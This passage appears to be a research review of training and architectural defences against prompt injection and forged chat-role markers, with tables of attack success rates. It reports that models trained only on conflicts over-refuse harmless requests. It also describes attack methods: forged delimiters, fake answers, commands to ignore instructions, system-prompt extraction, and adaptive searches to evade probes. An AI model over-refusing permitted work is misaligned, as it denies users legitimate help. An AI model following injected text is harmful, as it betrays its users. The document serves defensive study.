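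Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The tasks were easy, such as keeping a PIN secret, so a low score would reflect a failure to follow the right instruction rather than a lack of ability. A short program scored each reply. Another model wrote a message that conflicted with the right instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

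| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance in 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance in OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Correct handling of system and developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human testers found a successful attack | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary chats in which a judge preferred the reply to that of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
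| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

Training without the harmless tasks that looked forbidden lowered the average score for handling harmless requests from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. A model trained only on conflicts can evidently earn much of its reward by refusing anything that looks like a conflict.

One of the attacks kept out of training imitated a series of system messages, using ordinary words and invented priority numbers. Guo and colleagues report a significant improvement on it. But the attack used its own format instead of imitating the model's chat template, so it only partly tests resistance to forged boundaries.

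Hierarchy training could make a successful forgery more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that this training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, which makes correct labelling a security requirement. This argument fits Zhan and colleagues' comparison of base and conversational models, in which reserved ids strengthened the forged turns only after instruction tuning. OpenAI introduced hierarchy training in GPT-4o mini in 2024. The much later GPT-5.4, which presumably had similar training, obeyed forged user messages almost as often as real ones.

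### Training on forged boundaries

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) included forged boundaries in training. Its system accepts two separate inputs, a prompt from the developer and data from anyone else. Software places them in a template with reserved markers and deletes any text in the data that spells out a marker. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the characters around it into another.

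The researchers left half of the training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added a second instruction to the data. In the remaining quarter, they added a fake answer, forged delimiters and then a second instruction, so that the first task seemed to be over. The correct reply answered only the instruction in the prompt. Examples that had no data stayed as they were.

The added instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model couldn't tell from the wording which to follow. Chen and colleagues suspect this is one reason their method outperformed BIPIA, a similar method that used specially written injections. In their tests, a model trained with BIPIA still obeyed a simple command to ignore its instructions 54 percent of the time, while a model trained with their method never did. The methods also differed in their base models and in how they set up new markers,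 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

The table shows how often an injected command to print a particular word succeeded.

| Attack | Llama-7B, ordinary training | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, ordinary training | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Most successful near copy | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Unrelated delimiters | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
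| Text that another model revises repeatedly | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text found by a search that uses the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ had little effect on the models' usefulness. A judge preferred Llama's replies to those of a reference model 67.2 percent of the time without StruQ and 67.6 percent with it. For Mistral, the share fell from 80.0 to 78.7 percent.

An ablation by Chen and colleagues suggests that training plays a larger role than reserved markers in defeating near copies, though they credit the markers. They tried five combinations of reserved markers and ordinary-text delimiters, all with the same training and a filter on the data. The strongest forgery succeeded only 1 percent of the time in every combination, including one with no reserved markers. Using reserved markers throughout produced the most useful model.

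The choice of training examples made a much larger difference. In another ablation, the researchers used ordinary delimiters and no filter, and measured the strongest of six handwritten attacks:

| Altered training examples | Strongest attack | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 67.2% |
| Second instruction in the data | 16% | 66.0% |
| Forged delimiters and a second instruction | 3% | 66.1% |
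| Both kinds | 0% | 66.0% |
| Whole query in the wrong delimiters, with a rejection as the answer | 70% | 60.3% |

The last row shows that teaching a model that some delimiters are wrong isn't enough. The training examples in that row had no second instruction in the data, so the model never practised choosing between two instructions based on their position. It learned to reject some legitimate queries and became easier to attack.

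The filter also had to remove pairs of hash marks. The researchers had given one reserved marker the starting vector of "###", and a forgery that used two hash marks in place of that marker still worked somewhat. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that an ordinary token can stand in for a marker if its input vector is suitable.

The attacks that still worked often didn't depend on a false boundary. When another model revised the attack text, 68 percent of the resulting injections were closely related to the real task. For example, if the task was to run some code, the injection was code that printed the attacker's word. Better boundaries might not stop such an attack, because it makes the attacker's goal look like part of the task. StruQ also covers only single queries with one prompt and one block of data, while an agent's conversation has many more boundaries.

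### Adding the wrong answer to training

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separation between prompt and data but trains the model on a preferred and a rejected reply to each example. In one example, the prompt is a request for a Python function, and the data contain a description of the function followed by an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred reply supplies the function, and the rejected reply answers the injected question. About 90 percent of the injections are plain instructions, and the rest include forged delimiters.

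The training method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

L = −log σ(β·[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π(y₊) and π(y₋) are the probabilities the model assigns to the preferred and rejected replies, π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities before this training, β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start of training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. StruQ directly raises only the probability of the right answer, whereas this loss also penalizes the answer to the injected instruction.

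*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign reduced the success of handwritten attacks and strong optimization attacks to about zero. StruQ used similar delimiters and a similar filter but remained vulnerable to optimization attacks, so the improvement probably came from SecAlign's new training objective rather than a clearer boundary, although SecAlign also started from a model that already followed instructions. The paper also presents attacks designed around the model's architecture to break defences of this kind, so near-zero success rates for older attacks aren't enough to judge how secure SecAlign is.

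### Whether resistance to one cue carries over

Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against three kinds of injection that relied on misleading content and the other against four kinds that used forged markers. The training was otherwise the same, and they found almost no carry-over from one type of injection to the other.

Each copy seems to have learned to discount the cue that was misleading in its own training. The one exception was that training against misleading content helped somewhat with foreign marker formats. If both errors came only from a weak reading of the reserved markers, strengthening that reading should have corrected both.

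StruQ's results look more encouraging because training only on forged delimiters also made plain injections less successful. But each forgery included a second instruction that the model had to ignore, so the training covered both cues. StruQ also measured which instruction the model obeyed, not whom it named as the source, and a model can learn to ignore every instruction in the data without identifying who wrote it. Edelman and colleagues didn't train a copy on both kinds of injection, so their experiment doesn't show how well combined training would handle new forgeries.

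### Putting the role into every token

A reserved marker appears only at a boundary, so the model has to use attention to carry its information to the tokens that follow. Several designs instead attach the role to each token before the first layer. The simplest adds a learned role vector:

xₜ = E[tokenₜ] + R[roleₜ]

E is the usual table of input vectors and R is a table with one vector per role. Suppose the word "send" has the vector (0.4, −0.2), the user's role vector is (0.3, 0) and the tool's is (0, 0.5). The model receives the sum of the word and role vectors, which is (0.7, −0.2) if the user wrote the word and (0.4, 0.3) if a tool returned it from a web page. The server takes the role from its own record of the messages, so a forged user turn in a web page still gets the tool's vector at every token, including the forged markers.

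Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed this design in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025), and Panickssery and Ackerman proposed a similar one in *Role embeddings* the same year. According to Edelman and colleagues, both found that it increased resistance to prompt injection, but neither tested forged markers. That test would be especially informative because the vector conflicts with the forgery at every position.

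A role vector makes the role easier to read but doesn't force the model to use it. If writing style identifies the sender just as well throughout training, training does little to make the model rely on the vector instead. Similarly, the toy model of Edelman and colleagues did not learn to ignore lookalike markers from clean conversations. Wang and colleagues suggest using controlled tests like theirs to check whether role vectors actually make models separate roles.

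A design called ASIDE rotates the input vectors of data instead of adding to them. In two dimensions, a quarter turn changes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at right angles to the original. ASIDE rotates all data tokens in the same way, so the angles between them stay the same, which preserves the relations between words. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the purpose as separating instructions from data, a simpler distinction than the full set of roles. The words of a forged user turn in a page would still be rotated as long as the server had classed the page as data.

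The same paper combines a role signal on every token with StruQ's delimiters and preference training like SecAlign's. It also extends the hierarchy beyond the three or four levels of earlier work. Combining methods makes sense if they fail in different ways, but then it is harder to tell which one caused an improvement.

*Multi-stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each role its own stream of tokens. The stream directly identifies each token's role, and a forged header in a tool's output stays in the tool's stream. Edelman and colleagues report that this design also increased resistance to prompt injection, even though the model had not faced forged markers. Like role vectors and rotations, separate streams require changes to both the model and the software that serves it, so a company that only rents access to a closed model can't add them.

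### Leaving a gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues used each token's position number, a signal that models already receive. If the system's part of the prompt ends at position k, the user's part begins at k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. The order within each part doesn't change. The table shows a short prompt with a gap of d = 512, in which the system's task is to extract verbs and the user's text begins with "Translate".

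| Token | Usual position | Position with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Extract" | 4 | 4 |
| End of the system turn | 8 | 8 |
| Start of the user's header | 9 | 521 |
| "user" | 10 | 522 |
| "Translate" | 12 | 524 |

"Translate" is still two places after "user", but its distance from "Extract" has grown from 8 to 520. With rotary position encoding, where attention depends on distance, the gap changes only the connections that cross the boundary. The attacker can't remove the gap because the server assigns the position numbers.

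The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning that also retrained the input vectors of the header markers, and fine-tuning that used the gap, all on the same harmless examples. The table shows how often the models resisted each type of attack.

| Model and attack | Ordinary | Retrained markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, request for a summary of the secret | 90% | 93% | 85% |
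| Llama-3-8B, command to ignore instructions | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, extraction of the system prompt | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, attempt to force access | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B, extraction of the system prompt | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, attempt to force access | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Retraining the markers changed little, but the gap greatly improved resistance to extraction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the markers' signal is too weak and that a cue on every token works better. This is plausible, but the type of task already identified the role in the harmless training examples, so the models could do well in training with little use of the retrained markers. Training on StruQ's conflicting examples instead might have made the markers more effective.

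The gap also helped less than better training data in one comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning with the swapped examples raised Llama's resistance to extraction to 96 percent, compared with 62 percent for the gap without them. Adding the gap to training with those examples still helped when general sentences came before the system's main instruction.

The gap only slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on an ordinary password-checking task, from 98 percent to 96 or 97 percent, depending on the gap's size. The experiments covered only a system message followed by a user message and, as Edelman and colleagues note, didn't include forged markers. A gap might be less distinctive in a long conversation, where tokens inside the same web page can be more than 512 positions apart. A gap also marks a boundary without indicating a role, so an agent with several kinds of message would still have to work out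 whose turn had begun.

### Comparing the model's reading with the server's record

The server records which message every token came from, and this record is correct even when the model mistakes the source. Edelman and colleagues use the record to detect forgeries. As the model reads a tool result, a linear probe estimates at each token whether the model is treating the text as tool output. If the estimate differs enough from the server's record at any token, the system flags the whole result. Because one token can trigger the flag, an attacker can't hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text to lower the average discrepancy.

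Edelman and colleagues trained these probes on conversations of random tokens that contained no injections. They call the probes' success surprising and don't explain it. One possible reason is that when nothing in the text identifies the sender, the probe has to learn how the markers themselves change the activations, which is why Ye and colleagues used role-neutral web text. An injection that misleads the model seems to change the activations in much the same way, so the probe detects it.

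Edelman and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using injections that ranged from pure imitation of a user to complete forged turns. They counted only injections that had misled the model at least once in eight attempts. The probes detected more than 99 percent of these at a threshold that produced no false alarms on 2,156 clean samples. At a threshold set for a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, the probes flagged none of another 1,000 clean conversations.

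At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a company that processed a million clean tool results a day would get about 1,000 false alarms daily. The disruption would depend on whether the system blocked the result, asked the user or just kept a record. The probe adds very little computation and doesn't change the model, so the model's replies stay the same when nothing is flagged.

The researchers also trained probes to distinguish clean text from injections, using 400 conversations of each kind. These did worse than the role probes, and worse still when the injections in their training data had no forged markers. A probe trained to recognize known attacks can miss a new kind, much as the fine-tuned copies of Qwen did. The role probe can't detect an injection that the model follows while correctly treating it as tool output.

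### The probes around Claude Opus 5

Anthropic runs probes in many of its products. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5, they inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that "looks like an injected instruction". Edelman and colleagues describe them as linear probes. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't specify whether the probes compare the role the model infers with the role the server recorded, so the results are evidence about probes in general rather than the role method.

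Anthropic tested the probes with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each scenario. "Reasoning" in the table means the model could think before acting.

| Model and setting | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, reasoning | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
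| Opus 4.8, coding, no reasoning | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding, reasoning | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use, reasoning | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The probes stopped about two-thirds of the coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 5 and three-quarters of those on Opus 4.8, but they made little difference for Mythos 5. In a separate test of web browsing, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, but Anthropic had combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so it's unclear how much the probes contributed. The section gives no false-alarm rate for the probes.

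These low figures and the results of Edelman and colleagues, in which Opus 5 carried out a forged user's everyday request every time, can both be true because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's scenarios have harmful goals, which a model may reject whoever seems to be asking, so the attack rate could be low even if the model were completely confused about the source of the request. Anthropic had also optimized its coding attacker against earlier models before using it on Opus 5, and the card doesn't report separate results for forged turns.

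### Attackers who adapt to the repair

Most of these fixes look most effective when tested against a fixed set of attacks. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in which human testers and adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, often had success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Ye and colleagues see this as evidence that current defences memorize known attacks. But an adaptive attack can also succeed by persuading a model that has identified the roles correctly.

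Guo and colleagues tested their own model in this way. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen copy of the improved GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate started low but rose steadily. They also recruited 127 people and offered extra pay for successful attacks. These testers averaged 52 attempts per task on the improved model, up from 33 on the original, and still succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks. When a second copy of the model checked each reply for violations, their success rate fell to 7.1 percent. The same check had barely improved average resistance on the fixed tests.

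Edelman and colleagues tested their role probes on unfamiliar injections, including some with an instruction to lie about the source, but not on text optimized to evade the probes. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model could train a similar probe and search for text that misleads the model while keeping the probe's score low. Such text should be hard to find if the model and the probe depend on the same internal signal, but the search might succeed if the model can act on a forged turn without that signal.
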